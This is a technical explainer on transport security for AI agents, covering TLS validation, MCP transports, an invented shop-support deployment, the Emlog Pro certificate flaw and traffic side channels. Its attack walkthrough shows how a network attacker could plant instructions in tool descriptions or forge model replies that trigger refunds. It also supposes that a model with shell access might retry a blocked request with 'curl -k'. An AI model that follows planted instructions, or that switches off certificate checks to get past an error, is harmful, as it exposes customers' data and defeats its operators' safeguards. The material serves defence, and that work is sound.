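# Transport security for AI agents: TLS enforcement, certificate pinning, and the division of responsibility between toolkit and deployment

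## How TLS protects an agent's connections

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts a connection between two programs, protects the data on it from alteration, and lets the program that opened the connection check which server answered. Browsers use it for every address that begins with "https". AI agents rely on it for the same reasons, but they face an added difficulty because they act on what they receive, often before a person has seen it.

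On a network, an agent is a client program that runs in a loop. It sends a model provider a request containing the prompt, the conversation so far, a list of available tools and an API key (a secret string that identifies the customer). The model's reply may contain a tool call, structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The agent program carries out the call, since the model cannot. It sends the arguments to whatever provides the tool, often over another connection, and includes the result in its next request to the model. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents discover and call tools, describes the same sequence. A single question from a user can lead to a dozen connections to the model provider, tool servers and sometimes other agents.

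An attacker who can read this traffic gets the API key and any private data in the prompt. If the attacker can change the traffic, they can replace the model's reply with a tool call that, for example, emails a file to an outside address. A person might notice a forged web page, but the agent has no independent way to tell that the model didn't write the tool call, so it will probably carry it out with its own permissions.

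HTTP, the protocol that carries most of these requests, has no encryption of its own, so anyone between the two ends of a plain HTTP connection can eavesdrop, tamper or forge messages (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*). HTTP over TLS (HTTPS), which prevents this, became a standard in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the delay to the cost of certificates and the difficulty of installing them.

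### The handshake, step by step

Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current text of the standard, lists three properties that a TLS connection should have. The client knows who the server is, only the two ends can read the data, and nobody can modify the data without detection. All three should hold even if the attacker controls the entire network. To get there, the two sides begin with an exchange called the handshake:

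1. The client sends a ClientHello message. It contains a random number, the TLS versions and ciphers that the client supports, and a key share, which is the public half of a key pair that the client has just made.
2. The server answers with a ServerHello, containing its choice of version and cipher and a key share of its own. Each side combines its private half with the other's public half and arrives at the same secret. In the classic Diffie–Hellman form, the client sends $g^a$, the server sends $g^b$, and both compute $g^{ab}$, all modulo a large prime. An eavesdropper who has seen $g^a$ and $g^b$ has no practical way to get from them to $g^{ab}$. From here on, both sides encrypt what they send.
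3. The server sends its certificate, then a signature over the handshake, which it makes with the private key that belongs to the certificate, and then a Finished message. Finished is a checksum over the handshake that only a holder of the shared secret can compute.
4. The client validates the certificate, checks the signature and the checksum, and sends its own Finished message. If a check fails, it closes the connection.
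5. The two sides exchange application data, here the agent's HTTP requests and the replies. TLS cuts the data into records and protects each one separately, so that a changed record fails its check on arrival.

The checksum at the end protects the first two messages, which are sent unencrypted. If an attacker deleted the newer TLS versions from the ClientHello to push both sides onto an old, weak one, the client and server would have different records of the handshake, and the check would fail. The 2026 text also forbids negotiating TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

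In the ordinary handshake, the agent sends the API key only after step 4, so if a check fails, the connection ends without exposing any secrets. As a shortcut, TLS 1.3 also lets a client that has connected before send "early data" with its first message, under a key from the previous session. Rescorla warns that the protocol does not guarantee protection against replay of this data, so an attacker who records it may be able to send it again on a new connection. Replay hardly matters for a request that fetches a document, but it could matter a lot for a tool call that makes a payment.

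An observer of a correctly protected connection can still see the network addresses and, unless the endpoints pad it, the amount of data. The host name is usually visible too, because the client puts it in the ClientHello. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the host name where both sides support it.

### What certificate validation checks

A certificate is a signed file that ties a public key to one or more host names. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that issues certificates, normally after checking that the applicant controls the name. The client keeps a trust store, the set of CAs it accepts, which the operating system or language runtime usually supplies. A typical trust store holds more than a hundred CAs, and nearly all of them can issue a certificate for any name on the internet.

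Take an agent that wants to reach api.model.example. Validation consists of three checks on the certificate that comes back.

The client checks that the server's certificate is signed by a CA, whose own certificate may be signed by another, and that this chain ends at a CA in the trust store. Without this check, an attacker could create and sign their own certificate for api.model.example in a minute, and the client would accept it.

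The client also rejects a certificate before its start date or after its end date. The end date limits how long a stolen key or a former domain owner's certificate remains useful. That date may come too late, so Rescorla adds that implementations should generally support revocation, the means by which a CA withdraws a certificate early.

The host name check compares the name the client meant to reach with the names in the certificate. It stops an attacker with a genuine certificate for evil.example from presenting it as the model provider's. *Service Identity in TLS* (Saint-Andre and Salz, 2023) sets the rules. The client must check only the certificate's subject alternative name field and ignore the older free-text "common name". A wildcard may stand only for the whole left-most label, so a certificate for \*.model.example covers api.model.example but not eu.api.model.example. The client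 takes the expected name from its configuration or the URL. The comparison does not use the address returned by the domain name system (DNS), so the check is useful against an attacker who has tampered with DNS.

Certificates are public, so an attacker can download the provider's real one and present it. It would pass all three checks, but the attacker lacks the private key needed to produce a valid signature in step 3.

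Validation depends on the agent starting with the right hostname. An agent may take a URL from a web page, a tool's result or the model's own output. If that URL points to evil.example, validation confirms only that the agent has reached evil.example.

### Encryption without validation

Many HTTP libraries let programmers turn off certificate validation, and some do so to get past a certificate error. The URL still starts with "https", and an eavesdropper still can't read the traffic. But the two sides agree on a secret at step 2 of the handshake, and the client verifies the server's identity only at step 4. If the client skips that check, the connection is encrypted, but the server could be anyone's.

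If a client does not validate certificates, an attacker on the network path can intercept its ClientHello and answer with their own key share, which gives the client and the attacker a shared secret. The attacker then sends a home-made certificate for api.model.example and signs the handshake with the matching key. The signature and the checksum are both correct, so the client continues and sends its API key and prompt. Meanwhile, the attacker opens a second, valid TLS connection to the real provider, forwards the request, and passes back the reply, altering it if they wish. The attacker can read all the traffic even though both connections are strongly encrypted.

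According to Rescorla, a client that uses the key in a certificate without validating the certificate has no protection against an active man-in-the-middle attack unless it authenticates the server in some other way. The TLS standard forbids applications from working like this without explicit configuration or a specific application profile, but it leaves the designers of higher-level protocols to decide how to interpret certificates. A library can therefore complete a correct TLS handshake with the wrong machine.

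### Mutual TLS, termination and pinning

In mutual TLS (mTLS), the client also proves its identity with a certificate. The server requests the certificate during the handshake, and the client replies with it and a signature made with its private key. Most connections to model providers don't use mTLS. Only the server presents a certificate, and the client sends an API key or a token inside the encrypted channel. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live tool servers on the public internet, of which 40.55% offered their tools to any client that connected, without authentication. Another 29% relied on static tokens or API keys, which anyone who reads the traffic once can reuse.

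TLS termination is the point where traffic is decrypted. This may happen in the service itself or at a load balancer or gateway in front of it, in which case the traffic may travel the rest of the way over plain HTTP. The three properties hold only up to the termination point. An intercepting proxy, common on company networks, deliberately terminates TLS to inspect traffic, then encrypts it again under its own certificate.

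Certificate pinning means accepting only a certificate or public key fixed in advance, even if a trusted CA has issued another.

### Where an attacker can stand

The easiest place for an attacker to intercept traffic is a shared local network, such as office or café Wi-Fi, or a badly separated segment of a data centre. An attacker there may be able to read other machines' traffic and can often trick those machines into sending it through the attacker's machine. A developer's laptop running an agent is the obvious target. With validated TLS, the attacker can only observe the traffic's sizes and destinations or block the connection.

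A compromised router is already on the connection's path, whereas compromised DNS sends the agent to the attacker by giving it a false address for a real name. An extension called DNSSEC signs DNS answers, but Bucknall and colleagues report that its adoption remains below 10%, so the main protection is the host name check. This check works well when the attacker controls only the DNS server that the agent consults. It can fail if the attacker controls the DNS records of the provider's domain, because a CA may rely on those records to decide who owns the name and may issue the attacker a genuine certificate.

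An agent's traffic may pass through two kinds of proxy, which are easy to confuse. The first is a forward proxy, which may carry all of the host's outgoing traffic. For an https address, the client normally asks this proxy to open a tunnel and performs the TLS handshake with the real server through it. A malicious proxy that tries to answer in the server's place therefore fails certificate validation, unless its CA is in the agent's trust store. The second is a relay that the agent calls by name, such as a service that resells access to several models under one address. TLS protects the connection to the relay from outsiders, but the relay is itself the server, so its operator can read every prompt and write every reply.

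The last position is another workload in the same cluster. A cluster is a group of machines that runs many containers, and a workload is one of the programs in them. An attacker who takes over an unrelated container may be able to reach the agent's internal tool servers directly. Ordinary TLS does not prevent this, because the tool server identifies itself to any client that connects. The server has to authenticate its clients, for example with mTLS. Plain HTTP is also most likely to remain in use for internal traffic, because people assume the network is private.

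TLS does not protect against an attacker who already controls the agent's process or host, because the data is unencrypted at both ends of the connection.

### MCP's local and remote transports

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification defines two standard transports, only one of which is meant to cross a network. In the local transport, stdio, the agent's MCP client starts the tool server as a subprocess on the same machine. The client writes messages to the server's standard input and reads replies from its standard output, one message per line, so there is no network connection to encrypt and no certificate to check.

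In the remote transport, Streamable HTTP, the server is an independent process that can serve many clients. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the client to send each message as its own HTTP POST to a single address, and the server answers with one JSON object or a stream of events. Zhou and colleagues say that a stdio server stays inside the host's trust boundary, while an HTTP server has the same transport security requirements as any web application. The specification's short list of security rules for the endpoint covers checking where a request originated, binding to the local machine and authenticating connections, but not TLS. Whether a connection uses TLS depends on whether its URL begins with "https" or "http".

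The choice of transport does not always determine whether data crosses a network. A stdio server often wraps an online service, so it opens its own network connections, which do not pass through the agent's MCP client. According to the specification, the stdio message format also works unchanged over a TCP connection, but a custom transport built that way would send data across the network unencrypted unless its author added encryption. A Streamable HTTP server can also run on the same machine as the agent. Under the specification, it should then bind only to 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself, so that other machines cannot connect.

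Avoiding the network does not make stdio safe in general. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the firm OX Security disclosed in April 2026 that the official MCP libraries pass the command that starts a local server straight to the operating system, so anyone who can edit the agent's configuration can run any program. Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that the protocol assumes a trusted configuration and that whoever builds the host application is responsible for safeguards.

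### Toolkit and deployment

That reply raises the practical question of who is responsible for what. The TLS standard leaves certificate handling to the layers above it, and MCP leaves many safeguards to developers and users. The work then falls to either the toolkit or the deployment.

The toolkit is the library, SDK (software development kit) or framework an agent is built with, including any governance library that runs inside the agent's process to check its actions. One toolkit setting is the HTTP client option that turns certificate validation on or off. The deployment is everything set by whoever runs the agent: hosts, containers, network rules, proxies, certificates and environment variables. For example, the list of CAs in the container's trust store is a deployment setting.

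A toolkit's defaults affect many developers at once. Mondoo's *GHSA 9h52 p55h vw2f*, a copy of a security advisory, describes a flaw in the Python SDK for MCP that let a malicious website send requests to an unauthenticated tool server on a visitor's machine. The website could do this by pointing its domain name at a local address, an attack called DNS rebinding. Version 1.23.0 fixed the flaw by changing a default, so developers who created local servers in the SDK's standard way were protected once they upgraded, even if they didn't know about the attack.

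However, a toolkit cannot fully secure its connections by itself, even when it validates certificates correctly. If it uses the container's trust store and an administrator adds a proxy's CA to that store, the toolkit will accept the proxy's certificate for api.model.example.

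## Mapping an agent's connections and what each one exposes

Before anyone can decide whether the toolkit or the deployment should protect a connection, they have to know that the connection exists. An inventory for this purpose needs five columns:

- the destination, written as the exact URL, because a diagram easily hides the difference between "http" and "https"
- the program that opens the connection
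- the data and credentials that the connection carries
- the encryption
- the point of decryption

The program that opens a connection matters because each program makes its own TLS decisions. A strict setting in the agent's HTTP client does not affect a tool server that the agent starts as a subprocess, because that server uses its own HTTP client.

### Finding the connections

The agent's configuration files are the easiest place to start. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists where common agent programs declare their MCP servers. Claude Desktop uses `claude_desktop_config.json`, Codex uses `~/.codex/config.toml` and Cursor uses `~/.cursor/mcp.json`. Many programs also read a file inside the project folder, such as `.mcp.json`. The paper's detector for unapproved agents on Windows machines reads only the files in the user's profile, so it misses servers declared in project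 files. A reviewer therefore has to search the code repositories too.

The inventory should next record the model's address as set in the running process, because it may differ from the default in the source code. Most agents and SDKs let the user change it with one environment variable, such as `OPENAI_BASE_URL` or `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. The traffic may go to the provider, to a cloud platform that resells the model under the customer's own subdomain, to an aggregator that offers many providers' models at one address, or to a model on the same machine.

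An agent's configuration does not show the connections that its tools open themselves. The entry for a local MCP server is usually a command that starts a package, with no remote address. The reviewer has to read the package's code or run it and watch what it contacts. On Linux, `ss -tnp` lists only the TCP connections open at that moment, with the process that owns each one.

Watching an agent's network traffic also gives an incomplete picture. A company firewall can record an encrypted connection to an address but not the program that opened it, and the address may not identify the provider, because many providers share a content-delivery network with unrelated services. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* could match such an address to a provider only while the machine's DNS cache still held the name, which was one to five minutes. It detected an agent that connected intermittently in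 about one scan in three. These figures are rough because they come from a small test with artificial agents on one workstation, but a single snapshot will clearly miss connections. It is safer to log connections while the agent performs every kind of task it has, then compare the log with the configuration and explain each difference.

Two kinds of connection are easy to overlook. Launching a local server through a tool such as `npx` can download the package from a public registry. A remote MCP server that uses OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access to a user's account, may send the agent to a separate authorization server to get its access token. The authorization server needs its own row because it handles the credentials that control access to the MCP server.

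### An example deployment

The deployment below is invented, and so are all its names. Larkfield is an online shop that sells garden tools. Its support agent answers customers' questions about orders and can issue refunds. The agent is a Python program in a container, on a cluster that also runs the shop's other services. It has five connections:

| Connection | Destination | Opened by | Data and credentials | Encryption | Point of decryption |
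|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model provider | `https://api.model.example` | Agent | Instructions, customer messages, tool list, tool results; API key | TLS | Provider's front-end servers |
| 2. Courier's remote MCP server | `https://mcp.courier.example/mcp` | Agent's MCP client | Tracking numbers, delivery addresses; OAuth access token | TLS | Load balancer of the courier's hosting company |
| 3. Internal orders MCP server | `http://orders.internal:8080/mcp` | Agent's MCP client | Order history, refund commands; fixed access token | None | Not applicable |
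| 4. Address-checking web API | `https://api.addresses.example` | Local MCP server, a Node.js subprocess | Customer addresses; the address service's API key | TLS, under the subprocess's own settings | Address service |
| 5. Supplier's agent | `https://agent.supplier.example` | Agent's A2A client | Product numbers, delivery requests, replies; access token | TLS | Supplier's gateway |

Connection 5 uses the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for delegating tasks between agents. When a customer reports a broken part, Larkfield's agent requests a replacement from the supplier's agent.

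A local MCP server opens connection 4 to send each customer's address over the internet for checking. An inventory based only on the agent's own traffic would list the other four connections but omit this one.

Connection 3 uses plain HTTP because the developers regarded the cluster as private. It carries the shop's most sensitive commands and has the weakest protection.

Connection 1 carries the widest range of data because tool results go back to the model. Traffic to the model provider therefore includes tracking details from connection 2, order history from connection 3 and the supplier's replies from connection 5. Even if connection 3 is encrypted, the order history is still exposed if connection 1 is open to interception.

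The point of decryption is the hardest column to fill in, because a certificate shows the name of the service but not which machine holds the private key or what happens to the traffic after it is decrypted. For an outside service, Larkfield would have to ask the operator.

### What an attacker can read and change

Suppose an attacker has got onto the network path between the agent and the orders server, for example through a compromised router. A customer asks about order 4417. On connection 3, the attacker sees the following:

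1. The agent asks the server for its tools. The request includes the access token in a header, and the attacker copies it. The token works for anyone who can reach the server until somebody revokes it, so the attacker no longer has to wait for the agent.
2. The server replies with the name, description and parameters of each tool. The attacker learns that `lookup_order` and `issue_refund` exist and how to call them.
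3. The agent calls `lookup_order`, and the server returns the customer's name, address and purchases.
4. The agent calls `issue_refund` with an amount, and the server confirms.

An attacker who can also alter the traffic can tamper with any step. In step 2, for example, they can add an instruction to the description of `lookup_order` for the model to also pass every order it looks up to the supplier's agent. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that agents read tool descriptions as trusted context before deciding what to send to a tool. If the toolkit fetches the tool list once and keeps it, one altered reply can influence the rest of the session.

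In step 3 the attacker can change the order's status from "delivered" to "lost". The agent then issues a refund, which is the right response to the false information. This attack needs no hidden instructions, so a filter that scans tool results for instructions would not detect it. In step 4 the attacker can raise the refund amount while the request is on its way to the server. The agent's log would still show the original amount.

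Connection 1 uses TLS, but if its client did not validate certificates, an attacker on the path could do more damage there than on connection 3. They could steal the API key, read the agent's instructions and accumulated tool results, and forge a model reply that contains a tool call. A false tool description or result has to pass through the model, which may ignore it, although Canale and Soulis cite benchmarks in which agents followed planted instructions in a substantial share of cases. A forged model reply goes straight to the toolkit, which runs the tool call. The model's training against harmful requests offers no protection here because the attacker wrote the reply.

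The forged call can use any tool the agent has. It could issue a refund on connection 3 or request a delivery on connection 5. Perfect TLS on connection 5 would not prevent the delivery request, because the agent itself would open that connection with its own valid token. Checks that run after the model's reply would still work. For example, if the toolkit refuses refunds above £50 or asks an employee to approve them, it will do the same for a forged call.

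A stolen access token may expire within an hour, while a stolen API key often works until someone replaces it. A stolen OAuth refresh token can also give lasting access, because a program can exchange it for new access tokens. GitLab's *GHSA-r7g4-qg5f-qqm2* (2026) describes a flaw in Nodemailer, a Node.js library for sending email. Its code for fetching OAuth tokens accepted any certificate, which exposed the client secret, the refresh token and the access tokens to anyone who could intercept the request. A local MCP server that sends email might well use Nodemailer, and the agent's own certificate settings would have no effect on it.

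### Emlog Pro: a documented case

Emlog Pro is a website publishing system written in PHP. Its AI features call a language model and carry out the tool calls in the model's replies. The connections to the model were open to the attack just described. The flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2026-67598 Detail* (2026), confirms the main facts.

All four functions that make AI requests in `include/service/ai.php` turned off two certificate checks in cURL, the library that makes the HTTP requests. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` controls whether the certificate must chain to a trusted authority, and `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` controls whether it must match the host name. Site owners had no option to turn either check back on.

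An attacker on the network path could therefore present any certificate, take the API key from every AI request, and inject forged replies that the tool-call code might act on. The entry lists two tools within reach, `query_database` and `update_config`, so someone who could forge a reply might access the site's data or change its settings without an account on the site.

The full entry in the CVE catalogue, MITRE's *Emlog Pro 2.6.23 TLS Certificate Validation Disabled in ai.php* (2026), was published on 3 August 2026 and credits Ilhomjon Rustamov with the discovery. It lists every version up to 2.6.23 as affected and names no fixed version. VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE number, scored the severity at 9.1 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system and 7.4 under version 3.1. NVD had not made its own assessment when it published its entry.

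These scores reflect how much an attacker could do more than how easily they could do it. Both include a high rating for attack complexity. The attacker must first get onto the network path, and CodeAnt AI's *Disabled TLS Cert Validation (CWE-295) in Emlog Pro AI* lists a rogue Wi-Fi access point and a compromised gateway as ways to get there. On 4 August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in the record that a proof of concept existed and that attackers could not readily automate the attack. Neither official entry reports an attack on a real site.

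Each inventory entry should say whether the client validates the certificate, and someone should check that it does. For Emlog Pro, a reviewer who wrote "TLS" in the encryption column because the URL began with "https" would have been wrong in practice.

### What measurements of MCP servers cover

Two studies from 2026 contacted MCP servers on the public internet and recorded how the servers controlled access. Both are relevant to connection 2, but neither measured encryption.

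The larger study, by Zhou and colleagues, surveyed 7,973 servers and is the source of the earlier figure of 40.55% without authentication. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, and sent each one the opening message of an MCP session to see whether it answered correctly. Two researchers then checked a random sample of 100 servers and found one false positive, so the count is probably sound.

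Many of the open servers may hold little of value. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection and found that most were tests or demonstrations. However, one server that its owner had meant for internal use exposed more than 5,000 customer records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers, to anyone who connected.

The same study tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. In 114 of them, anyone could register a client program and choose the address where the server would send login codes. An attacker could register their own address and trick a user into approving the login. The code would then go to the attacker, who could exchange it for an access token. Every step of this theft can happen over valid TLS. The 119 servers are less than 5% of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the study. The researchers needed servers that let them register automatically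 and complete a login, so the result may not hold for the rest.

Padilla's study was smaller, but he tested the servers' behaviour in more depth. In four runs during July 2026, he gathered candidate servers from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and public certificate logs. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 with a program that looks for weaknesses such as command injection. He reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers.

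Padilla reports that 380 of the 414 servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. Some of these used fixed tokens or API keys, so not all of them were open to everyone, although his discussion at one point calls them "unauthenticated". He counted servers that required no credential at all in only one of the four runs, where he found 106 of 464, or about 23%.

His choice of servers probably also raised the 91.8% figure. He left out servers that rejected his first messages, as a server that properly requires OAuth would tend to do. On the same measure, about 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study lacked OAuth. That figure is the better estimate for public servers in general, because the sample is more than ten times as large and includes servers that denied the researchers access.

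Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers he confirmed on 21 July were gone three days later. An inventory that lists a third-party MCP server can therefore go out of date within days. If a server's owner gives up its domain name, someone else can register it and get a valid certificate for it.

Neither study gives a figure for plain HTTP, expired certificates or self-signed certificates. Zhou and colleagues assume that TLS is intact, and Padilla excludes interception from the attacks he considers. His data would also be a poor basis for such a figure, because one of his sources, the certificate logs, lists only hosts that have a certificate, and he seems to have merged addresses that differed only in "http" and "https". Neither study covers servers on private networks, so the share of internal MCP servers that run on plain HTTP, as Larkfield's orders server does, is unknown.

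### What correct TLS still leaves exposed

TLS protects data in transit but doesn't restrict what the server does with it. The courier on connection 2 can write any tool description, and Larkfield's agent will receive it intact. The courier can also change a description after Larkfield has reviewed it. Padilla tested for this by requesting a server's tool list twice, at least 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and comparing the results. His program reported signs of manipulated tool definitions, including changes of this kind, on 47 of the 414 servers, though he warns that such counts are estimates. A model gateway can likewise change the model's replies.

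An outside observer can also learn something from properly encrypted traffic. Most model providers stream a reply, sending it in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but barely changes its length:

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

Here $C$ is a small constant. The sequence of sizes and the gaps between them depend on the reply, and therefore on the question.

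McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this pattern reveals the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated Quora questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, keeping 20 of the 100 versions aside for the test. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged). Random guessing would score about 50%.

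Real traffic would contain far fewer conversations on the topic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models they report 100% precision at 5–20% recall, which means an eavesdropper would miss most target conversations but wouldn't flag any others by mistake.

That projection is less certain than it sounds. For four models, the reported precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to exactly 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm in a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, would produce that number when scaled to 10,000. So "100%" appears to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms on a couple of thousand questions, which is too few to establish an error rate below one in 10,000. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the research, also warns that the volume and variety of the data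 limit the projections. The experiment shows that topics leak, but not that anyone could find one conversation in 10,000 without false alarms.

All the measurements predate the providers' fixes. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft add an "obfuscation" field of random text, varying in length, to each piece of a streamed reply, and Mistral's parameter "p" has a similar effect. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%.

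The drop looks small, but McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably no longer practical with current techniques. Their earlier tests offer some support for this. A model with a best score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall, so nearly every alarm would have been false. They also tried sending tokens (the words or word fragments that a model produces) in groups of five, and adding fake packets. Each method reduced the leak, but none removed it. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

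These tests used single chatbot questions. An agent's traffic has more structure, since each task produces its own sequence of model requests and tool calls. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that encrypted traffic can reveal which agent someone is using, what the agent is doing and roughly what kind of job the user has. For instance, an observer who identifies a medical diagnosis agent in the traffic could guess that the user is a doctor.

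Microsoft advises users concerned about the leak to choose providers that have added protection, to use a VPN on untrusted networks, or to turn off streaming. Turning off streaming is often easier for an agent than for a chatbot, because no one is watching the words appear. Even with streaming off, an eavesdropper can still see the total length of the reply and how long it took. For Larkfield, whose agent mostly discusses late parcels, the leak hardly matters, and encrypting connection 3 is far more urgent. A law firm or a clinic might reasonably turn streaming off.

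## Enforcing TLS inside the toolkit

In Emlog Pro, each of the four functions that called a model set its own certificate options, so the same mistake appeared four times. A toolkit can avoid this by sending all its requests through one connection function and putting the checks there. In Larkfield, such a function can protect every connection except number 4, which a separate program opens.

### What the connection function should check

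Before connecting, the function should refuse any address that doesn't start with `https`, because even the first plain HTTP request carries the access token. The usual exception is a server on the same machine. Pydantic's *SSL*, part of the documentation for the Python HTTP library httpx2, notes that developers typically reach such servers over unencrypted HTTP. The exception should cover only `127.0.0.1` and its IPv6 equivalent, `::1`. A private address such as `10.0.0.5` usually belongs to another machine, so traffic to it crosses a network. The function also has to parse the URL and compare the whole host, because checking only the start of the URL would let `http://127.0.0.1.evil.example` through.

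Even a request to the local machine can leave it. According to Pydantic's *Environment Variables*, httpx2 sends plain HTTP requests through the proxy set in `HTTP_PROXY`, unless `NO_PROXY` lists the host. In a container that sets `HTTP_PROXY` but not `NO_PROXY`, a request to a local address may travel to the proxy unencrypted, with its token. The function should therefore turn proxies off for local addresses.

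For all other addresses, the function checks the certificate's chain, dates and host name. It should have no parameter for skipping these checks, since somebody will eventually use it to get past an error and forget to change it back.

The toolkit should also set a minimum TLS version. TLS 1.2 is a sensible minimum for public services, and TLS 1.3 for connections where one organisation runs both ends. These minimums cause few compatibility problems. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), a scan of language-model services on the public internet, found over 13,000 instances using TLS 1.3 on port 443, the standard port for HTTPS, and only two using TLS 1.0. Encryption was much less consistent on other ports. The study also counts TLS 1.2 as deprecated, which is too strict, because the current standard forbids only 1.0 and 1.1.

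Redirects need a separate rule. A redirect tells the client to repeat its request at another address, and with status codes 307 and 308 the client resends the whole request, including the body. If a server redirects from `https` to `http` and the client follows the redirect, the prompt or tool call crosses the network unencrypted even though the configured address was correct. Many HTTP libraries remove the standard `Authorization` header when a redirect leads to a different host, but they may still send an API key in a custom header such as `X-Api-Key`. A server behind a TLS-terminating proxy is a likely cause, because it receives only plain HTTP and may therefore redirect to `http` addresses. An attacker on the network path can't forge this redirect, because it arrives over validated TLS.

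Internal servers often have certificates from a company's own CA, which standard trust stores don't include. A developer whose toolkit can't accept that CA will be tempted to use plain HTTP or turn validation off. The function should therefore take a file of CAs as a setting. For an internal server, this file should replace the standard CAs, so that the agent rejects any certificate a public CA issues for `orders.internal`.

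Finally, the function should fail closed, raising an error and sending nothing when a check fails. It must not retry without validation or over HTTP. The toolkit usually passes a tool's error back to the model, and a model that can run shell commands may respond by trying the same request with `curl -k`, which skips validation. It is safer to log the details for a person and tell the model only that the service is unavailable.

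### The function in pseudocode

```
function send(request, ca_file = none, redirects_left = 3):
    url = parse(request.url)

    if url.scheme == "http" and url.host in ["127.0.0.1", "::1"]:
        client = new_http_client(proxy = none)

    else if url.scheme == "https":
        tls = new_tls_settings()          # not the process default
        tls.check_chain_and_dates = true
        tls.check_host_name = true
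        tls.minimum_version = "1.2"
        if ca_file is none:
            tls.trusted_cas = system_trust_store()
        else:
            tls.trusted_cas = load(ca_file)   # error if missing or empty
        client = new_http_client(tls)

    else:
        raise InsecureAddress(url)

    response = client.send(request, follow_redirects = false)

    if response.is_redirect:
        target = resolve(response.location, base = url)
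        if response.status not in [307, 308]
           or origin(target) != origin(url)
           or redirects_left == 0:
            raise RedirectRefused(target)
        request.url = target
        return send(request, ca_file, redirects_left - 1)

    return response
```

An origin consists of a scheme, host and port, so comparing origins blocks a switch from `https` to `http` or a move to another host. If the handshake fails, `client.send` raises an error, which the function deliberately doesn't catch. A real toolkit would build each client once and reuse it, since a new handshake for every request is slow.

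The function creates new TLS settings because other code in the same process may have weakened the default ones, as happened in the SageMaker case below.

### What current SDKs do by default

The official Python SDK for MCP meets some of these requirements. Its newest release is Model Context Protocol's *mcp 2.3.0* (2026), from 2 October. The details here come from the version 2 documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Client transports*. When a developer passes the SDK a URL, it builds an httpx2 client that validates certificates against the operating system's trust store. The SDK needs Python 3.10 or later, which refuses TLS versions older than 1.2 by default.

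The SDK follows a redirect only if the scheme, host and port stay the same, or if the redirect goes from `http` to `https` on the same host. Any other redirect produces an error. This rule applies even if the developer supplies a client with redirects turned on, and it also applies to the SDK's OAuth code.

The exception for `http` to `https` redirects is risky because the client sends its first request, including the token, over plain HTTP before the server can redirect it. Each MCP message is a separate POST, so this can happen again with every message. The leak is easy to miss because the agent works and the server's log shows HTTPS requests. Changing the configured address to `https` prevents the leak.

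The documentation describes no rule against plain `http` addresses, and its examples use one for a server on localhost. A developer who needs a token, a proxy or a custom CA builds an httpx2 client and passes it to the SDK, which changes only how the client handles redirects. If that client has `verify=False`, the SDK connects without validating server certificates. Larkfield therefore has to add the address check itself and make sure nobody passes in a client with weakened TLS settings.

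Version 1 of the SDK used an older library, httpx. Projects that haven't migrated can stay on version 1 by limiting the version they install, as Model Context Protocol advises, but version 2's redirect rule may not protect them.

Anthropic's Python SDK, which connects programs to its Claude models, also uses httpx. Supermodel Tools' *_DefaultHttpxClient Class* reproduces the code for the SDK's default client, without naming the version. This client follows redirects unless the developer sets `follow_redirects` to false. Turning redirects off is sensible, because a model provider's API rarely needs to redirect a prompt. The code doesn't change the certificate settings, so httpx validates certificates by default. A developer can replace the client through the SDK's `http_client` option.

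An agent that uses both SDKs may have two trust stores in one process. The MCP SDK uses the operating system's store, while httpx normally uses certifi, a Python package containing a list of public CAs. If an administrator adds the company's CA to the operating system's store, MCP connections will accept it, but connections to the model may still fail. A developer who sees only the model connection error could easily conclude that the CA is broken and turn off validation.

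The documentation is inconsistent about these defaults. Pydantic's page lists certifi as httpx2's default, but the MCP documentation lists the operating system's store. Debian's *ssl.md*, a copy of the httpx 0.28.1 documentation, states that httpx ignores `SSL_CERT_FILE`, the variable that names a file of CAs to trust. At least one user has found that httpx does use it. Passing explicit TLS settings to both clients is better than relying on the documented defaults.

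### How validation gets switched off

Most of the ways to turn validation off fit on one line, so a reviewer can search for them:

| Setting | Where it appears | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| `verify=False` | Python code using httpx, httpx2 or requests | One request, or every request from one client |
| `rejectUnauthorized: false` | Node.js code | One request, or every request from one connection pool |
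| `-k` or `--insecure` | A `curl` command | That command |
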